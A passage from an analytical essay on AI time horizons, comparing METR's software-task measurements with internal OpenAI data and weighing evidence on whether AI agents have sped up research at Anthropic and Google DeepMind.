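Measuring horizons on real work produces a much larger shift. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the fast pace.

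Adding those 18 months to Lifland's date would count the difference between METR's tasks and real work twice, because Lifland chose ten years largely to allow for it. The underlying requirement was six work months on real tasks. Faisal gives OpenAI's internal horizon, after an adjustment by Naam, as about 16 minutes, which is 11.9 doublings short of six work months. This is close to the 11.3 doublings in the table, so Lifland's correction looks roughly the right size. The dates would also be similar if both horizons grew at the same pace, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

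### Whether capability has units at all

Gregory Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so these measures can usually rank two models but can't show how far apart they are. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but one point on a test isn't always the same amount of ability. A student who gets 6 out of 10 in mathematics is probably better than one who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call the first student 50 percent better.

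The distance between two time horizons depends on the unit. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of just under five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. If every hour represented the same amount of capability, the step between them would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. The same step is only 1.3 doublings, which sounds more reasonable, but the data don't show that doublings are the right unit either.

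Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, rises in a fairly straight line, while the time horizon curves steeply upward. Lewis thinks the two charts show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes.

He also questions whether the index can confirm METR's results. *METR Time Horizons* treated it as a check because both showed faster progress in 2024. But people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in the benchmarks could make progress appear faster on both measures without any change in the models.

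This objection does not rule out thresholds. Deciding whether an AI has reached one requires only a ranking, which Lewis accepts. Predicting when an AI will reach one requires the trend to continue, which it can do even if its steps are unequal amounts of capability. But the number of doublings left is a poor measure of how much better AI has to become. Lifland's threshold is more than five times as many doublings away as METR's, but the improvement it requires could be far more than five times as large or only slightly larger.

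## Whether success on checkable software tasks carries over to research

METR measures time horizons on tasks that a program can score. AI research also includes work that no program can score, such as deciding which experiment to run, and nobody knows how much worse agents are at it. Forecasters who accept a one-month horizon and those who require a horizon of years disagree mainly about the size of this gap.

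Kwa and colleagues expected other abilities to rise along with software skill, and Jurkovic allowed only three months of progress for learning to work without ready-made tests. If they are right, an agent's horizon on research should be shorter than its horizon on software by a modest and fairly stable factor, k. Research would then reach any given horizon later than software by

delay = D × log2(k)

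where D is the doubling time. At 3.6 months per doubling, a tenfold gap would cost one year.

Forecasters who require a horizon of years expect a bigger gap. FutureSearch allowed 18 months for missing feedback alone, and Lifland's figure rose from six months to ten years partly for the same reason. The gap could also widen over time. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, notes that training by reward is harder where success is less well defined. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months on software but only every 7.2 months on research, k would double every 7.2 months. A horizon of several years on software would then be weak evidence about research.

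### Messy tasks and unfinished work

For METR's 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources, an environment that changes during the task, and irreversible mistakes. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted, with each extra messiness feature lowering the mean success rate by roughly 8 percent. If each feature kept cutting the remaining success rate by 8 percent beyond the range METR tested, an agent that completes half of METR's average tasks at some length would complete 18 to 31 percent of equally long tasks as messy as a research paper. If its success rate also fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, its horizon on those messier tasks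 would be about three to six times shorter, which is a substantial reduction but less than three doublings.

Agents also improved on the messier tasks at about the same pace as on the tidier ones, with no sign of a plateau, which suggests that the gap in performance is stable. But even METR's messiest tasks were tidier than most research, and a program still scored them.

In August 2025, METR reported a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed the code as a project's maintainers would, and judged none of it ready to use. Some of it lacked documentation or tests of its own, and some was badly written.

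Although the agent's success rate fell from 38 percent to zero, it would still have saved a company some work. METR estimated that a person could make the code that passed the tests usable in 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the whole task would have taken. A later METR study of newer agents found a smaller drop. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed a popular coding benchmark's tests, although the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism.

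These experiments concern the quality of code, and an agent can learn to write documentation. They provide less evidence about whether an agent can tell a promising idea from a dull one.

### METR's tests of judgment

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tried to test this more directly. They added longer tasks, on which horizons kept doubling, and also gave models work that resembles parts of AI research and has no answer key. They asked models to design new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored, and to score philosophical arguments. Scoring arguments is similar to reading a research proposal, because a researcher has to judge the quality of the proposal's reasoning before any result can confirm it.

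According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did. Faisal says that no model met the standard on judgment-heavy work.

METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while it rates the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". So judgment has improved, though a design can presumably be above METR's bar and still be of no use to its staff. Two verbal grades a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and nobody can yet say whether models are improving at this work as fast as they are at coding. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

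The design task is demanding because METR's staff build such tests for a living, and a design is useful to them only if it is better than what they already have. Mediocre ordinary code might still save an engineer a good deal of time, but mediocre designs would not help METR, however many there were. The poor results on open-ended work did not surprise Sayash Kapoor, who doubts that agents are becoming reliable fast enough. But Kapoor also called the more creative tests a welcome change and thought that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

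The results fit both sides' expectations of a gap between software tasks and research. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that an AI able to complete METR software tasks that take a person a work week can also do a work week of research, since designing one evaluation doesn't necessarily take a person much longer than a work week.

### Software projects that would take a person years

In a 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argues that horizons also differ enormously within software. For tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no ideas beyond those already on the internet, he estimated that the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on 1 March 2026. This estimate assumes that the models can spend as much as a person would cost. He expected the horizon to reach years to decades by the end of the year.

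Greenblatt expected the 90% horizon to be far shorter than the 50% horizon, more like hours or days. That gap would be unusually wide. If the 50% horizon were five work years and the 90% horizon three working days, each doubling of task length on METR's kind of curve would divide the odds of success by only 1.3, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5, and the 80% horizon would be a little over a month. Task length would then hardly affect the success rate, which Greenblatt says mostly reflects other differences between tasks.

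He attributes the long horizons to a process in which the agent first writes tests or a benchmark for the project, then works for a very long time to raise its score on them. When the agent gets confused or makes a bad decision, it can see the damage in the score and repair it, so few mistakes are fatal. Several agents can write tests separately to guard against errors in the tests themselves.

Easy checking therefore helps both developers, who can use it to train the model, and the agent, which can use it while it works. Greenblatt thinks the second benefit is larger. He divides tasks into those the agent can check for itself, those that only the developer can check during training, and those that are hard for anyone to check. He sees a much larger drop between the first two groups than between the last two.

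He thinks most of the roughly 20-fold gap between these projects and METR's tasks exists because METR's tasks are harder to check and to improve step by step. If he is right, METR's tasks may already share some of this difficulty with research, and an agent's results on them would be a better guide to how it would do at research than its results on a giant programming project.

Greenblatt tested the idea, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He wrote software to coordinate the agents and set them two programming projects that he thought would take people three to 30 work years. The agents did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on them, with one or two hours of written guidance and some reminders to keep going. In one project, their software came close to a commercial product or beat it in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. The code was poor. The agents often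 made mistakes obvious to a person who had barely looked at the project, and he thought 15 minutes of human advice a day would have helped a lot.

He also gave the same system a problem in AI research that was easy and cheap to check. The agents had to improve something that people had already optimized well. They made as much progress as a strong professional would make in somewhere between a few days and a little over a week. They mostly adjusted what was already there. They were bad at finding ideas, choosing which to pursue, and deciding how long to spend on each.

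### A compiler and a browser

Greenblatt also cites a project in which Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates code into instructions a processor can run. The agents worked for about two weeks in early 2026, cost around $20,000, and produced about 100,000 lines of code. Their compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system, but it relied on an existing compiler for one small part of that job, and the programs it produced ran slowly.

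Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had announced an even larger project a few weeks earlier. Hundreds of agents, some planning the work and others carrying it out, wrote a web browser of more than a million lines of code in about a week. Developers who downloaded the code soon complained that it would not compile. After Cursor repaired it, the browser could display real pages, with visible faults. The number of lines was evidently a poor measure of how much of a browser the agents had built.

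Both projects had unusually good ways to check the work. Programmers have been writing tests for C compilers for decades, and anyone can compare how a new browser displays a page with how an older one does. The specifications for both are public, as is the code of several compilers and browsers, and the models had probably seen some of that code in training. That exposure can't explain everything, because Greenblatt says some of the large tasks he knows of had no solution on the internet.

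A rival explanation is that this work is easy to divide. A browser has separate parts for reading the page, arranging the text and drawing it, plus hundreds of small features that different programmers could add in any order. On this account, the agents completed many tasks of a few hours each. Tom Cunningham proposes measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. By that measure, the browser would take far less time than the years one programmer would need, and it would not be surprising that agents finished it.

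The compiler shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. While the agents worked through small test programs, each could take a different failing test. The Linux kernel was in effect one enormous test, so they all ran into the same bug, fixed it separately, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini got them moving again by using GCC, an established compiler, to build most of the kernel and the agents' compiler to build the rest. This better check made the work divisible by showing which files caused trouble, so each agent could work on a different one.

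The two explanations imply different things for research. If checking matters more, AI companies can extend horizons in research by building good benchmarks that are easy to run for more of it, but if division matters more, benchmarks won't help much with research in which each experiment depends on the last. Greenblatt's research problem was easy to check and still yielded only about a week of progress, against months on the programming projects, which suggests that easy checking is not enough. However, this is a single problem, and he chose one where improvement was hard to come by. He explains the result by saying that the problem needed ideas, and he accepts that algorithm-heavy software is also difficult to build by small improvements.

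Only some AI research resembles the compiler task. Redwood Research's essay gives examples such as writing a fast version of an experiment from a precise description, building internal tools, and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. Most other research is either expensive to check, because checking it requires a large training run, or takes judgment to set up and interpret. Greenblatt is unsure whether building new training tasks for AI resembles the compiler task, because it's hard to tell a good training task from a flawed one and unclear how much harm the flawed ones do.

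If his March estimate was right, AI had by then reached METR's one-month threshold at 50 percent reliability on this kind of software task, and perhaps exceeded it, while people were still doing most of the thinking at AI companies. A forecaster who accepts one month as the threshold for transformative AI must therefore mean a month on harder tasks than these.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

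OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026 as a sequel to its September report, estimates how often agents completed without human help the tasks that OpenAI's researchers had actually given them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures for two ranges of task length, which OpenAI bases on estimated human effort.

The calculation below estimates a rough horizon by drawing METR's curve through the two success rates. It treats the shorter tasks as 2.8 hours long and the longer ones as 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the ranges.

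| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

A 50% horizon of about two hours is 18 times shorter than the 40 hours METR measured for GPT-6 Astra. At 80% reliability, the gap is about 30-fold if GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is eight hours. Naam found a similar gap, a factor of 33, but used the models' scores on Epoch AI's index to estimate what METR would have measured. Greenblatt had estimated only a two- or threefold difference between METR's tasks and an AI company's internal tasks.

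The growth rate gives more support to the view that abilities carry over. The implied 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold in seven months, which means it doubled about every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than the trend from 2019 to 2025. Greenblatt thought that judgment improves mainly through pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and that pretraining advances two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. At that speed, horizons on these tasks would double every seven to 11 months instead of every five.

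The 80% horizon barely moved, which may partly explain why Naam found such slow growth at that success rate. But this horizon is far shorter than the shortest tasks in the table, so its estimate depends on the slope of a line through two points. Success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the line and kept the 80% horizon from rising much.

It is also unclear whether the gap to METR's tasks is growing. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14 times OpenAI's March figure, compared with 18 times in October. But the March ratio compares models from different companies, and it could be anywhere from six to 78 given the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude.

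OpenAI's results also vary with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. On October's curve, success falls by that much when tasks become about 40 times longer. Monitoring tasks may well be shorter, though, which would explain some of the gap.

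Ease of checking does not obviously explain the order. Code for serving a model seems easier to test than a report that a training run is healthy, because the code should give the same answers as before at a lower cost. But the code has to work on thousands of expensive chips at once, and Greenblatt excludes much large-scale optimization from his easy category for that reason. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI still considers people "central to AI development".

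### Why the two horizons may not be comparable

OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. They may have delegated mostly simple tasks in March and, as they came to trust the agents, much harder tasks of the same length by October. The agents would then have improved more than the figures show. The researchers may also have learned which tasks agents are good at and stopped delegating the rest, in which case the agents would have improved less than the figures show. OpenAI warned, according to EconoTimes, that such changes prevent the figures from isolating progress in the agents themselves, whereas METR's tasks don't change according to what an agent can do.

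The standard of success also differs. An agent that asked one question halfway through a six-hour task and then finished it would presumably not count as unaided, even though it saved the researcher most of the day. In September, according to The Rundown AI, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human help. If that was still true in October, agents completed over 70 percent of such tasks when help was allowed, twice the unaided rate. This is only a rough estimate, because OpenAI changed its method between the reports. The September charts also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are probably common where results are hard to check.

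The biggest difference between the two horizons may be whose hours they count. METR counts the hours a skilled newcomer to the code would need. OpenAI's hours are estimates of human effort, and if they refer to its own staff, those people already know the code. METR's contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than METR's own staff. Multiplying OpenAI's 2.2 hours by that gap gives 11 to 40 hours, and the top of that range matches METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra.

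Almost none of the gap may therefore come from research being harder to check than METR's tasks. That would be the extreme case, because familiarity with the code should matter less on longer work than on the small fixes METR timed. A factor of five for familiarity, multiplied by three or four for messiness and judgment, would also produce the gap. Nobody can separate these causes without timing outsiders on OpenAI's tasks or giving METR's tasks to people who already know the code.

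### What a month of research would require

If the two horizons are comparable, agents' horizon is 18 times shorter on research than on METR's tasks. A forecaster who means a month of research at a 50 percent success rate should then wait for a horizon of about 3,000 hours on METR's tasks, or a year and a half of work. The research horizon was 2.2 hours in October and must double 6.2 times to reach a month. That would take until about August 2028 at METR's recent pace, or about May 2029 at the slower pace of OpenAI's figures. The horizon on METR's tasks would pass one month in mid-2027.

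The required horizon rises even if the whole gap comes from counting different people's hours. A month of a newcomer's work would correspond to between nine and 33 hours of work by someone who knows the project. That may be enough to automate many software tasks, as Kwa and colleagues claimed, but Ngo had in mind a month in which an expert masters a new field. If a one-month threshold is based on what experienced researchers do in a month, the METR horizon must therefore be longer than a month on either reading.

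This doesn't establish Lifland's ten years. His factor of 20 is close to the measured gap of 18, but he applied it to a requirement of six months of real work, and OpenAI's success rates can't show whether six months is the right amount. They also cover only tasks that somebody had already thought of and decided to delegate. An agent could finish all of them without ever choosing a research question, which is where agents impressed METR's judges least. Agents that need a person to choose the questions might still make that person much faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, believes they already do at Anthropic.

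## Whether longer horizons have sped up AI research

If a time horizon marks a milestone in AI research, research should speed up as horizons approach it. The best public 50% horizon grew about 40-fold between March 2025 and November 2026, so some effect should be visible by now. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. But Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly.

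### From a longer horizon to faster progress

An agent with a longer horizon can do a longer stretch of work before a person has to step in. Suppose an experiment takes a researcher 20 hours: ten to write the code, and ten to decide what to test, check the code and interpret the result. If an agent makes the coding ten times as fast, the experiment takes 11 hours, and the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast as before:

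speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s) = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 10) ≈ 1.8

Here f is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If the agent coded twice as fast, it would save only another half hour and raise the gain to 1.9. If it coded at the same speed but also did half of the deciding and checking at ten times the old speed, the experiment would take 6.5 hours, a gain of 3.1. So a longer horizon helps most when it lets AI do new kinds of work.

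Agents also create work for researchers. If the researcher spends two hours explaining the task and reviewing the agent's code, the gain falls from 1.8 to 1.5. Doubling the horizon may not reduce this work, because Kwa expects agents that need help half as often to fail in more complicated ways.

Faster researchers then have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Greenblatt has suggested that the pace of software progress is roughly proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45. AI also improves because companies train on more chips and buy more data. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt guessed that better software accounts for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress. With those numbers, the gain in the example shrinks between researcher speed and software progress, and again between software progress and overall AI progress.

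| What speeds up | Factor |
|---|---|
| Coding | 10 |
| All of the researcher's work | 1.8 |
| Software progress, with the same computing power for experiments | 1.4 |
| AI progress overall | 1.2 to 1.3 |

Greenblatt similarly estimated that in early 2026 AI was making engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR looked for the last of these effects directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not test the unreleased models themselves.

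The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR compared how fast scores on the index rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Brinsa explains that METR dated models by when most employees got access to them, so a model could count even if Anthropic never sold it. The newer internal models continue the steeper trend, which makes it hard to believe that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz points out that one could still argue this from public models alone.

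The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's objection about units applies here, because the newer models are clearly better, but whether they are improving twice as fast depends on the scale.

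The estimate also depends on the choice of models, and drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper.

Most of the METR team settled on a figure of about two for well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. They relied partly on evidence the public can't see, because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing this evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's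 conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

Cotra, who had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold of a doubled pace. Anthropic had just said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and four days after Cotra's essay it announced that it had. But the two comparisons use slightly different baselines. METR's is easier to double because it is the average rate between March 2024 and October 2025, including a slow stretch, while Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI gave much help.

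### How much of the doubling AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It also thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

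Anthropic's employees disagreed with one another. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up but now, with AI, try far more ideas, which is the mechanism in the 20-hour example. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50 percent. METR ruled out training compute, but companies also need computing power to run experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong reason to buy them more computing power, and some of the extra progress would then come from the extra experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, labor contributes 55 percent of the gain if labor and computing power grow by the same factor. If METR's 80 percent includes both effects, AI's labor would account for about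 44 percent of the acceleration.

Tadepalli's argument starts from an incentive, and METR did not verify how Anthropic allocates its computing power. One could fairly say that AI caused the whole gain at Anthropic, because Anthropic bought the extra computing power to make use of AI. But a company with equally good agents and no way to get more chips would speed up less, so predicting a speed-up from a horizon requires separating the effect of the agents from the effect of the extra computing power.

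Cotra works backward from a doubling in the overall pace of progress to estimate how much faster researchers must work. Software would have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps up to three times. If labor and computing power for experiments are equally important, researchers' labor has to grow by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, the gain in labor has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate of the gain needed today is tenfold, equivalent to giving researchers ten days of work time for every calendar day.

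In the 20-hour example, a tenfold speedup would mean finishing the whole experiment in two hours, so AI would have to speed up the deciding and checking as much as the coding. Yet METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". AI may still help people think and decide faster where it can't do the job alone. But a tenfold gain in every part of the work seems a lot to expect from such models, which is a reason to take Tadepalli's lower share seriously.

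Cotra notes that the figure fits informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The staff voted with emoji on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. On Greenblatt's numbers, a real 12-fold gain would make overall progress about three times as fast, which is the top of METR's range. Either the staff overestimated, or harder problems have already offset part of the gain.

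The size of the speed-up surprised people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within that year. Anthropic's redactions include the details about bottlenecks, so outsiders have little basis for judging how long the acceleration could last.

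### Google DeepMind's steadier record

Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

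AI was already writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of the changes. If all changes took the same effort, and AI handled the other 12 percent alone but gave no help with the 88 percent, coding would be only 1.14 times as fast. AI surely helps with the 88 percent too, so the true gain is larger.

By contrast, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in late November the Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build its successors. His remark, made in an interview, is weaker evidence than an index tracked over time.

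Both statements could still be true. According to Cotra, improvements get harder to find, so a company needs more research effort every year to keep its pace. AI could be supplying much of that effort at Google DeepMind even if the index rises no faster than before, since its rise might have slowed without AI.

Weaker agents could also explain the difference from Anthropic. Early in 2026, Greenblatt thought Google DeepMind's models were substantially worse at coding and agentic work, and guessed that its speed-up was much lower unless most of its staff were using Anthropic's models. That assessment predates Gemini 4. If Google DeepMind's agents have since caught up with Anthropic's, similar agents have produced quite different results at the two companies, and a forecaster can't infer the speed-up from the model alone.

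### Eight times the code

Code output per engineer at Anthropic has grown far more than the company's pace of progress. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers added eight times as much code per person per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports this figure but warns that it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the size of that overstatement.

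In the 20-hour example, every experiment needs ten hours of thought, however quickly the agent codes. If research worked like that, researchers could never write more than twice as much code, because they would run out of time to think. Kwa uses this to show that code must partly replace other work, or that much of the new code is of little use. For instance, a researcher might try five versions of an idea instead of spending a day working out which is best.

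His simplest model allows for such replacement. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, and their output of code rises by a factor M while AI helps with nothing else, then

researcher's gain = M^β

With β at one half, an eightfold rise in code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight). This estimate barely depends on how easily code can replace other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 over the range Kwa finds plausible. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers must be coding very fast to produce eight times as much, which frees time for thinking. If it is a good substitute, they have moved most of their hours into coding.

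The result depends much more on the value of the new code. AI probably speeds up writing unimportant code more than writing important code. It may also write more lines for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. The last column of the table applies Greenblatt's formula with computing power held constant.

| Assumption | Researcher's gain | Software progress |
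|---|---|---|
| New code is as valuable as old code | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| AI speeds up important code less | 2.3 to 2.7 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| The same, and AI code is 1.8 times as long | 1.8 to 2.1 | 1.4 to 1.5 |

An eightfold rise in code may mean that software improves only about one and a half times as fast, and that AI as a whole speeds up by less. The gain could be even smaller if people write code just because it has become easy and fun. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have built displays of how a project's tasks depend on one another and redone all of a project's statistics for a single check, neither of which they would have done by hand.

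Kwa doubts that long-winded code explains most of the rise. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output per person has more than tripled since. His central estimate is that coding agents alone make researchers 2.5 times as productive. Tadepalli's argument would allow that AI caused half of the doubling METR later found. If it did, then on Greenblatt's numbers researchers would have to be about 2.4 to 3 times as productive. Kwa's estimate falls within that range, though his figures are from the spring and Anthropic has had better models since.

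The staff's own estimates were higher. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that the fourfold gain in Anthropic's spring survey would mean AI helps the company as much as having all its technical staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. He thought this very unlikely. The answers may be so high because people report how much faster they finish tasks, including tasks that were hardly worth doing. In a May survey, METR (2026) tried to separate the speed of the work from its value by asking about both.

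### The same task with two models

An experiment could avoid these problems by timing people with and without AI, but that has become hard to do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe how their second study of programmers went wrong. They lost developers who refused to work without AI, had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

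In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned every participant to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as much as possible. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast.

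METR measured Opus 4.6 in February, and Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. At the average pace of recent years, the best horizon would have doubled about once in those four months. One doubling may therefore have saved people nearly half their time on this task, much more than the 20-hour example would suggest.

But the task was close to a best case. A program can time the script after every change, so checking takes almost no effort, and nobody had to decide whether the script was worth speeding up. The first few hours of such work also usually bring the largest improvements. If progress in the Opus 4.6 group had nearly stopped by the fifth hour, a slightly better result with Fable 5 would look like a large time saving. This was a pilot on one task, and METR published it as an unpolished note.

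METR's tests of newer models show a similar split between checkable work and judgment. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

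In September METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of how well it sped up the training of a small language model. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. The same model appears under another name in the assessment of Anthropic, so METR had already made this judgment when it found that the company's pace had doubled. Progress can evidently speed up a good deal while people still do essential parts of the work.

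### What the speed-up implies for thresholds

The best public 50% horizon was about one work week when METR found the doubling. Forecasters who favor low thresholds can cite this as evidence, since Rein, like Kwa and colleagues, had expected horizons of tens of hours to make a real difference to AI research.

The timing fits less well. METR compared the average rate of progress before October 2025 with the average rate after it. The best published horizon was still under three hours that October, and it doubled almost four times over the next year. If longer horizons were driving the speed-up, progress should have become steadily faster during that year, but a single average can't show whether it did. METR's view that other factors were important in late 2025 would help to explain why the speed-up started early, but it also means that longer horizons didn't cause all of the doubling in the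 rate of progress.

Horizons are also hard to use as an explanation for progress because they are themselves a measure of it. If AI companies found a better training method for reasons unrelated to AI's help, both horizons and benchmark scores would rise faster, and the two would appear linked. Horizons have sped up less than Anthropic's index. Their doubling time fell from about 135 days in 2025 to about 110 in late 2026, which means the pace increased by less than a quarter. That comparison covers several companies and two sets of tasks, and the increase is closer to METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers than to its 1.9 for Anthropic.

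A company's speed-up should also be matched with the horizon of the models its researchers use, which are newer than the public ones. Kwa thinks Anthropic probably had Claude Opus 4.6 in the last quarter of 2025. METR later put that model's horizon at about 12 hours, while the best published horizon at the end of 2025 was just under five hours. That would put Anthropic about 1.3 doublings ahead of the public record. With the same lead today, its researchers would be using a model with a horizon of about 100 hours, so the twofold speed-up would correspond to a horizon of two and a half work weeks instead of one. Companies can also use far more computing power on each task than their customers do, which may lengthen the effective horizon further.

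All of this is consistent with forecasts that require a horizon of a year or more for automated coding. Their threshold marks the point at which a company could do without its programmers, and Anthropic doubled its pace while its programmers were still at work. The speed-up is harder to reconcile with the six-month horizon that *METR Time Horizons* had linked to it, since even a 100-hour horizon would have to double more than three times to reach six months.

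Google DeepMind's record suggests that the link between horizon and speed-up is loose, or at least that it differs between companies. Kwa wrote in a note for METR that, to measure the link, researchers would have to record how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and coding by hand when they work on tasks of a given length with an agent of a given horizon. Screen recordings or coding-tool logs could supply this data. With data for several horizons, a forecaster could calculate how much human time each doubling of the horizon saves, and on which kinds of work the saving stops.
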